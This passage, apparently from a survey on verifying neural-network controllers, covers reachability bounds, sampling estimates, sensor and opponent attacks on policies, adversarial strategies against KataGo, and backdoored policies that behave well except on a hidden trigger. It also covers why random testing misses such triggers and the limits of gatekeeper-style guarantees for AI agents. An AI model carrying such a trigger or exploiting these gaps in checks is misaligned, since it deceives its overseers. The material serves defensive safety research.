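where G(i) is the probability of starting in region i, and P(i) is the probability that a run from there stays safe. If a reachability tool proves a region safe, P(i) is 1. If it can't, the cautious choice is to set P(i) to 0.

Suppose 99% of runs start in regions proven safe. The probability of failure is then at most 1%, even though the verdict for the initial set as a whole would be "unknown". If conditions change so that 20% of runs start in the other regions, the bound rises to 20%. The engineer has to update the probability of starting in each region but can keep the proofs.

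Dong and colleagues applied this to an underwater robot that learned to dock in a cage. For reachability, they used a faster version of POLAR that skips the polynomial approximation for neurons that are fully on or fully off. This cut the average time from 129 seconds to 6.7 seconds and gave tighter bounds. With the original version, the bounds grew so quickly that almost every starting region looked unsafe, and weighting could not have corrected the estimate.

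Dong and colleagues collected data in a water tank and assessed 500 starting states. Their estimate of the robot's reliability was lower than one from simulating individual runs, as expected, since a region counts as unsafe if its bound touches the cage anywhere. Each region's classification is proved, but the total is a statistical estimate because both the weights and the choice of regions come from samples. The method also needs a full model of the robot and its surroundings. To avoid crashing the robot, they launched it in the tank only from starts they had already verified, so the trials support the proofs but could not test the estimated failure rate.

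### Reachable sets estimated from samples

Engineers who lack good equations for the plant can also estimate the reachable set from runs of the real system. The estimate comes with a guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs end outside this set".

*Conformal prediction* obtains such guarantees from a model's past errors. Suppose a learned model predicts a robot's position after 50 steps, and an engineer compares its predictions with 999 real runs. The engineer uses the 900th smallest error as the margin. If a new run comes from the same distribution, it ends within that margin of its prediction with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the model is badly wrong, but the margin is then large. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that finds the error of a simple fitted model this way, then carries the initial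 set forward with zonotopes.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have drawn, so coverage with one particular set may be lower. More runs reduce this risk. For a target of 95%, Dietrich and colleagues needed 1,047 runs to be almost certain that the true coverage was within five percentage points of the target, and 72,347 for half a point. They also compared conformal prediction with the holdout method on a chaotic oscillator. With 1,500 test runs, the holdout method gave an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of runs outside the set, and conformal prediction gave 2.8%. They recommend the holdout method for a tight limit. Conformal prediction is more useful when the first estimate of the set is poor, because it also adjusts the set.

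Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal margins to train policies for plants with unknown dynamics. (*RAVE* addresses the same limitation of earlier verifiers, and also covers policies that choose actions at random.) They train a neural network to predict the plant's motion, find its margin of error at each step, and reward the policy for keeping the prediction plus the margin out of the unsafe set. They then check N new starting states. If a share v of them pass, their theorem gives

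probability of safety ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

where α is the permitted chance that a run leaves its margins, and δ allows for an unlucky sample.

On the cart and pole, these policies kept a high bound for at least 50 steps, while policies from five other methods had no useful bound beyond 20 steps. The approach also worked on a navigation task with 72 state dimensions, far more than in any closed-loop proof described above. Two of the other methods did as well on some quadrotor tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

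The bounds are modest. With the settings in the experiments (N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), the formula cannot exceed 83%, even if every starting state passes. The 1,000 real runs that Ma and colleagues used for calibration could have supported a much stronger claim on their own, since 1,000 runs without a failure would limit the failure rate to 0.3%. However, a training algorithm can use the margins, and an engineer can use them to check a new safety condition without collecting new runs. The theorem assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across starting states.

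A set that covers 99.9% of runs can still be a poor map of where the system goes. If one run in 10,000 takes a different route and ends 50 metres away, the set can leave out that route entirely and still meet its guarantee. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples it takes to get the shape right, so that every reachable state is within a distance r of the estimated set and the set extends no more than r beyond the reachable states. For a system with n state variables, they prove that the number needed in the worst case grows roughly as

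(e^(LT) · R / r)^n

where R is the size of the initial set, T is the horizon, and L limits how fast neighbouring runs can move apart.

If r is a tenth of R and the distance between neighbouring runs can double by the end, the lower bound for 95% confidence is about 115 samples with two state variables and more than a trillion with twelve. This bound applies to every method of estimating the set from independent samples, though particular systems may need fewer. The proof doesn't cover methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones.

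Liu and colleagues tested one such method on a simulated robot arm. According to their fitted trends, halving the error with ordinary sampling takes about 12 times as many samples when the arm has four state variables and about 65 times as many when it has eight. Targeted sampling reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. So the 3/N rule avoids this growth with dimension only because it bounds how often runs fail and does not locate the failures.

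### Mapping where a policy makes a bad decision

An engineer who knows where a policy goes wrong can collect more training data there or have a fallback controller take over. Researchers therefore try to map all the inputs for which a network gives a particular output. Marzari and colleagues compare four methods in their July 2026 survey, using results from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. The table gives averages over the VerticalCAS networks, the collision-avoidance advisers described earlier:

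| Method | Time | Share of the region found | Share of the map that is wrong | Boxes or other flat-sided pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6,352 s | 100% | 0% | 131 |
| PREMAP | 12.8 s | 90.8% | 0% | 15 |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 s | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 |
| RF-ProVe | 0.3 s | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 |

The three faster methods stopped near 90% because that was the target, so the table doesn't show how much they could have found with more time. PREMAP uses linear relaxation to prove that every input in its map gives the output in question. The other two rely on samples. As *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) explains, ε-ProVe samples a region and checks the range of the network's outputs. If the sampled outputs all fall on one side of the safety threshold, it labels the region safe or unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries again.

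RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs and collects the boxes in which every sample gave the output. Some of these boxes contain only a few samples and look better than they are, so the method tests them again. If n new samples from a box all give the output, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction R of the box does too, where

n = ln δ / ln R

This is the reasoning behind the 3/N rule. For 99.9% confidence that a box is at least 99.5% correct, n is 1,379. The confidence applies to each box separately, so a search that tests hundreds of boxes is more likely to accept a bad one. Without the second test, more than 3% of the map was wrong on two of the three reinforcement learning tasks.

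The difference between the methods was larger on Dubin's rejoin, a harder flight task. PREMAP found 78.7% of the region in 656 seconds, using about 1,000 boxes. RF-ProVe found 90.1% in 66 seconds using 136 boxes, but 0.3% of the boxes' volume was wrong. The exact method could not handle networks of that size.

Inputs outside an incomplete map are not known to be safe. If a map covers 90%, by volume, of the inputs that lead to a dangerous output, a fallback controller that takes over only inside the map will miss the other tenth. The missed inputs may be the common ones, because volume does not account for how often each input occurs.

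All these results apply to single steps, so the VerticalCAS maps show which advisory a network gives for each input, but not whether the aircraft then come too close to each other.

### When the inputs change

For a warehouse robot whose operating conditions are well known, a failure rate of 0.3% is more useful to the operator than a verdict of "unknown". The operator can compare it with the rate for human drivers, or use it to decide whether an extra sensor is worth its price. A worst-case bound cannot be used this way, and a combination of errors that will not occur in the robot's lifetime may prevent the bound from proving the robot safe.

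The estimate depends on the conditions as much as on the controller. In the running example, the chance of failure from x = 0.6 was one in a billion when one step in 32 had a disturbance of 0.7. With the same policy and plant equations, the chance is one in 64, or 17 million times as high, if half the steps have that disturbance. Someone who can choose the disturbances can make the system fail every time. A worst-case proof for disturbances of up to 0.7, where one exists, covers all three situations.

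More test runs under the old conditions would narrow the estimate for those conditions but would not show how likely an unsafe state is under new ones. The engineer can monitor the operational profile and test again when it shifts. This works for gradual changes such as wear or weather, but it gives little protection against someone who searches for inputs that cause failure, or who has trained the policy to misbehave on a trigger too rare for random tests to hit.

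## How a harmful policy can resemble a well-behaved one

A policy can do well in every ordinary test and still cause harm when someone interferes with it. A sensor adversary feeds false readings to a good policy, which then takes the wrong actions. An opponent in the same environment leaves the readings true but steers the system into states that were rare in training. Someone with access to training can also produce a *triggered policy*, which matches a good one except on a small set of inputs, where it acts harmfully.

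### False readings turn one policy into another

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of a sensor adversary, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) of readings the adversary may show when the true state is s. The adversary is a rule ν that picks one reading, ν(s), from B(s). The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the plant's next state depends on that action and the true state s.

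If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the adversary replaces it with

π_ν(a | s) = π(a | ν(s)).

The closed loop then behaves exactly as if π_ν were in control and the sensors were perfect. In the running example, the policy's action is −0.5x. An adversary that always makes the reading 0.2 too low changes the effective policy to −0.5x + 0.1 without changing the network, and the state settles at 0.2 instead of zero.

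With errors of up to 0.2 in either direction, each step halves the state and then shifts it by at most 0.1. Starting from [−1, 1], the bound shrinks to ±0.6, ±0.4, ±0.3 and ±0.25:

| What controls the action | Bound after 4 steps | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, exact sensor | ±0.0625 | ±0.000001 |
| Trained policy, sensor error up to 0.2 | ±0.25 | ±0.2 |
| Any policy within the action limits | ±3 | ±11 |

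The adversary makes the four-step bound four times as wide, but the bound is still far narrower than the one for an arbitrary policy, and the gap grows with time. The calculation allows any permitted error at each step, so the second row covers every policy the adversary could create, including ones that change from step to step, and an engineer doesn't need to find the worst one.

Finding it is useful for measuring lost reward, though. For a fixed policy, the value V(s) under the strongest adversary satisfies

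V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where p gives the probability of the next state s′, R is the reward, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The formula has the same form as the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion with the policy held fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly converges to the true worst-case value. In their three-state example, the policy that is best with true readings earns nothing against the adversary, while one that acts at random still earns something.

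### How much reward a sensor adversary can take away

If false readings barely change what the policy does, they should not cost it much reward. Zhang and colleagues made this precise using the *total variation distance* D between two sets of action probabilities. D is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of actions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. Their theorem is

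max over s of [V_π(s) − V_worst(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where V_π is the value with true readings and V_worst is the value under the strongest adversary. They gave the constant as α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·R_max, where R_max is the size of the largest possible reward. In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reported that this constant is incorrect and replaced it with

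α = 2R_max/(1−γ)².

The correction increases the constant by about 1% at γ = 0.99, a common choice, and by at most a third for any γ.

The theorem is useful only if false readings barely change the policy's action probabilities. The values of any two policies differ by at most 2R_max/(1−γ), so the theorem gives a tighter bound only if D is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, this requires that no permitted reading change the probability of any group of actions by one percentage point or more.

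A deterministic policy does even worse by this measure, because D is 1 whenever the action changes at all. In the running example, a reading error that changes the action from −0.25 to −0.26 counts as much as one that changes it to +0.5. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for this controller, although the reachable-state bound puts the state within 0.25 of zero after four steps. The reachability calculation uses the plant equations, which show that a small change in action has a small effect, whereas the theorem uses only the action probabilities and so applies to any plant. In practice, the theorem has been most useful as a reason to penalise sensitivity to readings during training.

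### The worst policy an adversary can induce

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies the set of all effective policies that an adversary can induce from a given policy. It proves that at least one of the worst policies lies on the set's *outermost boundary*, meaning that the adversary cannot push it any further from the original in the same direction.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns left with probability 0.5 when it gets the true reading, and the permitted false readings can change that probability to anything from 0.3 to 0.8. If the policy stays the same everywhere else, the expected reward either rises or falls steadily as the probability increases. The reward is therefore lowest at 0.3 or 0.8, and an attacker doesn't need to check the values in between.

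A policy on the boundary can be harmless. In the running example, readings 0.2 too low and readings 0.2 too high both give boundary policies. If the unsafe states are at the top of the range, the low readings push the state towards them and the high readings push it away, so the attacker still has to find the right direction.

Sun and colleagues built an attack, PA-AD, around this result. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the policy, and an "actor" computes the false reading that pushes the policy as far in that direction as the limit allows. This makes the search much smaller for Atari video games, where a reading is a whole image but the policy chooses from at most 18 actions. PA-AD reduced rewards more than earlier attacks on both Atari games and simulated robots.

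Many earlier attacks were short-sighted, choosing the sensor reading that caused the worst immediate action. A stronger adversary may let the robot take a harmless-looking action because it leads to a dangerous state later. Tests against a short-sighted attack can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case reward, while a certificate gives a lower bound. The two bounds are often far apart. Adding random noise to every observation can provide a certificate, because a small false reading then only slightly changes the distribution of what the policy sees. According to *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), the reward certified this way drops rapidly to zero as the permitted error grows, and the noise also reduces the reward when there is no adversary.

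The size of a certified error also depends on how the adversary may distribute it across the run. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) limits the combined error over the whole run, while Zhang and colleagues limit the error in each reading separately. If the errors in the running example may add up to at most 0.2 over four steps, the adversary does best by putting all the error in the last reading. The bound is then about ±0.16 instead of ±0.25.

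Zhang and colleagues proved that there isn't always a policy that does best against the strongest adversary, because doing better from one starting state can mean doing worse from another. Their proof covered policies that use only the current reading. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) extended it to policies with memory, which can sometimes detect false readings by comparing them with earlier ones. A best policy does exist once the engineer specifies how likely each starting state is. Kaplowitz and colleagues gave the first algorithm for approximating it and ran it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

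False sensor readings can greatly worsen the performance of a controller that otherwise works very well. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tests controllers that steer the turbines of a wind farm to raise its total power. One controller did very well with clean sensors, but against four of the adversaries trained to falsify sensor readings, the farm produced hardly more power than it would without any steering.

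### Opponents that leave the readings true

An attacker usually can't tamper with a robot's sensor readings. A pedestrian, for instance, can't add noise to a car's camera images but can step into the road. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent could defeat a trained policy using only its own movements.

The experiments used four games between simulated robots. The policies under attack, the "victims", had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each victim's policy stayed fixed, so the attacker could treat it as part of the plant and learn to beat it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The attackers trained for only 20 million steps.

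In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while a blocker trained as an adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one. The runner now won 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw rather than by blocking its way. Hiding the opponent also made the runner do worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

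The adversary's strange posture alone did not explain its success. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp were also unlike anything the victims had trained against, but they won less than 1% of the time in three of the four games and 30% to 50% of the time in the fourth, a penalty shootout. Most victims could handle unfamiliar behaviour unless an attacker had optimised it against them.

A sensor adversary changes which action the policy takes in a given true state. An opponent leaves that rule unchanged but affects which states occur, so in a reachability analysis its moves are disturbances in the plant equations. Suppose the running example's policy trained only on states in [−1, 1], and an opponent can push the state by up to w per step. If w is at most 0.5, [−1, 1] remains an invariant, so it doesn't matter how the network would act elsewhere. If w is 0.7, the opponent can push the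 state from 1 to 1.2, and what happens next depends on how the network acts outside the range it was trained on, which no training run has tested.

A proof of this kind would cover every opponent within the limits, however strange its behaviour. Nobody has one for the simulated humanoids because they have far more state variables than current tools can handle, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

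### Beating a superhuman Go program

The runner was not especially good at its game, so a more capable policy might have been harder to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

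The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version that did not search. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

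The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Human experts learned to use the same method, and it also worked against other Go programs. But most amateurs can beat the adversary. KataGo beats professionals, and those results did not show how badly it could lose to a weak player.

People still find it hard to beat KataGo with ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. The article does not mention him using the ring attack.

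### Defences and newly trained attackers

After learning of the ring attack, KataGo's developer added positions from it to the training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined the result, along with two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new attack each time. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

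The first two defences worked against the attacks they had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the finished programs:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
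| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |

The attack in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The transformer also lost to ring attacks, which rules out the network's design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the cause is probably self-play, which gives a program little reason to explore positions that neither side would normally choose.

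The defences did make attacks harder. Win rates against heavy search are lower than the 72% that the original adversary achieved against even heavier search. The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also notes that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. Defending against variants is harder because KataGo had to learn each one almost separately, whereas a person can tell that a slightly different ring poses the same danger.

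More recent work on other games has had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of training policies for two-player games, including league training, in which a policy faces a varied population of opponents. A newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against the policies from every method, and about 94% against those from league training. In an evenly matched game, no attacker should be able to win more than half its games on average against an unbeatable policy.

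*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies environments with more than two parties, where the attacker controls an agent that is not the victim's direct opponent. Retraining the victim against such attacks did not protect it well. PATROL, a defence based on game theory, worked only when there was one victim and one attacker with exactly opposed interests, and the defender already knew about the attacker's agent.

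Continued training against new attackers can still help. *GPT-Red* (2026), which studies language models rather than controllers, reports that a defender trained alongside an attacker became steadily better at resisting attacks held back for testing. Such an experiment shows improvement only against the attacks researchers tried, while a sound bound on the opponent's effect would prove that the next attacker will fail.

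### Policies with a hidden trigger

*PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a triggered policy, often called a backdoored one, as two policies joined by a switch:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger is present, and π_win(s) otherwise.

Here π_win is an ordinary well-trained policy and π_fail is one that makes the system fail. The trigger may be part of a single observation, such as a small patch in the corner of a camera image, or it may be a sequence. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives the example of four particular actions in a row, which an opponent could perform to set off the harmful behaviour.

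Someone who tampers with a policy's training can teach it to take a harmful action when a trigger appears. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) describe an attacker who wants the policy to take the chosen action whenever the trigger appears, and otherwise to earn as much reward as an untampered policy. They prove that both aims can be met together, because a policy can be optimal in every ordinary state and still take the harmful action in every trigger state. A high score on the ordinary task is therefore no evidence that a policy has no trigger, and further training on that task need not remove one.

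Random tests are unlikely to help if the trigger is rare. Suppose it occurs by chance once in a million runs. The probability that 100,000 tests all miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. By the 3/N rule, 100,000 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about three in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate. A 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once takes about three million runs.

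Comparing the two policies on average would not reveal the difference either. Andam and colleagues also prove a version of the lost-reward bound that uses the average of D over the states visited instead of its maximum. Suppose the trigger lasts for one step and γ is 0.99. Since D is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, its average is at most one in 100 million, so the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most 0.0002 times R_max. This bound is correct for ordinary runs, in which the trigger almost never appears, but it does not cover runs in which someone presents the trigger on purpose.

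A policy can have small harmful regions even if no one has tampered with it. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of agents for a grid game and for robot navigation, then used a verifier to measure what share of the inputs led to an unsafe decision. The unsafe inputs sometimes lay in regions so small that ordinary testing would probably miss them. These regions also moved unpredictably during training, so a map of the unsafe regions in one version of a policy may not apply to the next. KataGo's weakness is similar, since its self-play games rarely contained the dangerous rings.

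Some defences look for triggers directly. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes one that searches for sequences of opponent actions that make a policy perform badly. The defence then changes how the policy acts during use to avoid the harm, without retraining the network. *BehaviorGuard* and *PolicyGuard* also present defences that work while the policy is running. As with other forms of falsification, a search that finds no triggers does not guarantee that there are none.

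### When a bound can tell the two apart

A sound bound can rule out a harmful trigger even if no one knows what the trigger looks like. Suppose a triggered policy for the running example matches the good one everywhere except on an interval 0.0001 wide, starting at x = 0.7, where it applies +0.5. The initial set is [−1, 1], and the specification requires the state to be below 1.1 after one step. The state jumps to 1.2 from the trigger interval, which violates the specification, but a random start has only a one in 20,000 chance of falling in that interval.

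| Initial set | Method | Good policy | Triggered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | Ranges only | Unknown | Unknown |
| [−1, 1] | Lines, lower slope 0 | Verified | Not verified |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | Lines, lower slope 0 | Verified | Verified |

With only the action ranges, the upper bound is 1.5 for both policies, because both use actions from −0.5 to 0.5. The trigger lies in the initial set, so the bound covers it, but the result is "unknown" for both policies, which gives an engineer no reason to prefer either one.

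Linear relaxation bounds the good policy's next state at 1 or below, which is tight enough to verify it. No sound method can verify the triggered policy, because any valid bound on its next state has to include 1.2. Linear relaxation can therefore separate the two policies without being exact.

A verifier can show that the triggered policy is harmful by repeatedly halving whichever piece of the initial set it cannot verify. After 16 rounds, one piece lies entirely inside the trigger, and every run from that piece breaks the specification. This takes so few rounds because the bounds are tight enough to quickly verify the pieces without the trigger. With looser bounds, the verifier would have to split those pieces too.

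This condition matters for the controllers discussed earlier. Tran and colleagues' proof for the braking car rules out any trigger within its initial set that would, at some point in the first four seconds, leave the car unable to stop even by braking fully. The two older methods they tried failed on the same car within two steps, so they could not have distinguished its network from one with a trigger. No tool has yet verified the competition's docking network over its full initial set, so existing bounds cannot distinguish that network from a copy with a trigger, even if the original has none.

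In the last row of the table, the trigger lies outside the initial set. Both policies are safe when started in [−0.5, 0.5], so both proofs are correct, but neither covers x = 0.7. Rathbun and colleagues' theory places every trigger outside the set of ordinary states, although they note that attacks can also work with triggers that are merely rare. A proof whose initial set contains only ordinary states may therefore leave out the inputs an attacker would use.

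An engineer can declare a wider set of inputs. For example, if a controller also reads a status signal that is 0 in every normal run, the proof can allow the signal any value from 0 to 1. The proof then covers a trigger at 1, but the verifier has to bound the good policy's behaviour on many inputs the policy will never receive, and may no longer be able to verify that policy. To cover a trigger made of several inputs in a row, the analysis also has to follow enough steps and allow every possible sequence.

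If the declared sensor error is up to 0.2, an adversary can make any state from 0.5 to 0.9 look like 0.7, and so can reach the trigger from a fifth of the initial set instead of one part in 20,000. The good policy stays within 0.6 after one step under the same errors, so a bound that includes these errors can still distinguish the two policies.

The specification must also count the harm as a violation. If it allowed states up to 1.3, a sufficiently tight bound would verify the triggered policy too. From the trigger, that policy moves the state to 1.2, then back to 0.7, and repeats this forever. This keeps the state within the permitted range but, unlike the good policy, never brings it to zero. Only a proof that the state reaches the neighbourhood of zero would distinguish the two policies.

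## Whether proofs of this kind can extend to general AI systems

The closed-loop proofs described so far mostly concern networks with fewer than a thousand neurons, each doing one physical task. A general AI system, such as a language model that writes code and sends messages, has billions of weights and no fixed task. Some AI safety researchers still want the same kind of guarantee for these systems, and a British public programme is paying for tools that might provide it.

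### The case for a guarantee over all inputs

The argument for proofs starts from the harm a single failure could do. An operator can repair a warehouse robot that fails once in a thousand runs, but an AI system that controls a power grid, or acts faster than people can intervene, might do irreversible damage the first time it fails. Testing cannot rule this out, because by the 3/N rule even a billion runs without a failure allow a failure rate of three in a billion.

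Researchers have proposed three ways to improve worst-case behaviour: adversarial training, interpretability and verification. Only verification produces a proof. Adversarial training may stop searching for failures too early. Suppose the first kind of failure takes two seconds to find and each further kind takes twice as long as the last. The tenth then takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, though millions of users might run into the thirtieth much sooner. New attacks on KataGo have repeatedly succeeded, which fits this pattern. Interpretability examines the network's internal computation for signs that it would act harmfully in other conditions. It may find problems that no test has triggered, but nobody can guarantee that it finds them all.

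Some supporters would settle for a proof that rules out failures in which the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended, and would leave ordinary mistakes to other methods. Such a proof may be easier if a well-trained system satisfies the property by a wide margin, and if engineers train it with verification in mind. The navigation controllers in the ARCH-COMP competition show that training can make a large difference, but those networks had only 128 hidden neurons. A verifier also needs a precisely defined property, such as x ≥ 2, and nobody has defined "pursues an unintended goal" in a form that a verifier could check.

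### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Guaranteed safe AI* proposes building such proofs from three parts. A world model describes how the surroundings respond to the AI system, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In the control problems above, these were the plant equations, the unsafe set and the verification tool.

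The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificates it wants as quickly checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. The programme supports several researchers whose control work appeared earlier, including Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who work on supermartingale certificates.

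As ARIA first described the plan, the parts would form a "gatekeeper", an AI system that assesses other AI agents and reduces their risks. A policy without a proof would not be deployed. Supporters can therefore answer the complaint that bounds are too loose by saying that a loose bound only keeps a policy from being deployed. When linear relaxation with slope 0 returned "unknown" for the running example, a gatekeeper would have rejected a safe controller, wasting it but harming nobody.

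This answer depends on people obeying the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper rejects almost every useful system, a company whose competitors deploy without proofs has a strong reason to ignore it. Nora Ammann, the programme's director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

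### Who could write the specification

In the braking car example, one formula defines which states are dangerous. Critics doubt that anyone could write such a formula for a general assistant, because whether an output does harm can depend on how people use it. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong caption, and whether an answer about chemistry does harm depends on what the reader does next. Proving that an assistant meets a poor specification would give people false confidence in its safety.

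Supporters reply that many useful specifications are narrow. An engineer might prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. These properties are precise enough to check, but the first proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The dispute is therefore partly about whether enough narrow proofs would together establish that a system is safe.

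Ammann suggests another form of specification, which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. In the running example at x = 1.8, with a disturbance of 0.7 on one step in 32, the trained policy has about a 3% chance of reaching the unsafe set over six steps, compared with 17% if the controller does nothing. Comparing the two avoids attributing existing danger to the policy. Someone still has to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable, which Ammann treats as social questions for the people affected to settle.

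A third idea is to define catastrophic behavior with a trained judge instead of a formula. Engineers would train a slow, careful model of a human overseer, then prove that the faster system never does anything the judge would classify as catastrophic. The judge could make mistakes, and the proof would have to account for its verdicts over a whole region of inputs. Critics expect the proof to take far more computation than training. Supporters think the extra computation could be modest if the property is easy for the system to satisfy. None of the proofs described above used such a judge, so they provide little evidence either way.

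### Whether a model of the world can be accurate enough

A proof about an AI system that affects people needs a model that includes them. Critics point out that biology is far from having such a model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. Predicting what a new virus would do to a human body is much harder, and would also require detailed measurements of that body. The problem extends beyond biology, since Marzari and colleagues list changing and poorly known environments among the open challenges for controllers.

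Supporters again reply first that we can ask narrower questions, since checking a DNA sequence against a list doesn't require simulating a body. They also argue that an inexact model can be useful if it represents its uncertainty. Ammann wants models to allow *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. In the running example, the chance of failure from x = 0.6 was one in a billion or one in 64, depending on how often the disturbance occurred. If we know only that the frequency lies between those two cases, a sound guarantee has to use one in 64. Wider ranges are more likely to include the true value, but they make useful guarantees harder to obtain.

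Ammann would also check the model while the system runs, by comparing each observation with what the model permits. This would have caught the problem with the earlier controller whose actions took effect three steps late. Starting from x = 1, the model without the delay predicts 0.5 after one step, but the real state is still 1. A monitor could raise an alarm seven steps before the state leaves its supposed invariant. The alarm helps only if there is still time to act and a safe fallback exists. An AI agent may have neither once it has sent a message or published a file.

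### Larger networks

A more familiar objection is that the bounds grow, and Ammann accepts much of it. A direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, so Ammann proposes neural certificates. The certificates described earlier for trained policies covered systems with two to six state variables, and a power grid has far more.

Another reply is to leave the large model unverified and have it write a small controller or program, with a proof that its output is safe. Nath and colleagues did something similar when they verified a small tracking controller instead of the planner. Critics answer that systems restricted in this way would be hopelessly uncompetitive with large models that act directly. That probably depends on the task. A small controller might be enough to balance supply and demand on a grid, but it could not replace an assistant that answers questions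 on any subject.

### What differs for language-model agents

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When it works as an agent, it reads the record of its task so far, writes a command or message, and receives a result that is added to the record. This is a closed loop, but its state gets longer at every step, whereas the braking car always has two state variables. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible records of 1,000 tokens. It is also unclear what initial set to declare, because changing one word can reverse an instruction's meaning.

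Marzari and colleagues examine a simpler case, *recurrent* networks, which compress the past into a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. Verification requires knowing which hidden states real histories can produce. If the verifier encloses them in a box, the box will usually include states that no history produces, and the verifier may report failures that can't happen. Even with a perfect test for which hidden states are possible, finding all the unsafe ones exactly is computationally intractable.

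Current language models are mostly *transformers*, which look back over the history itself. They use *attention*, a weighted average of information from earlier positions. If position i has score z_i, its weight is

w_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

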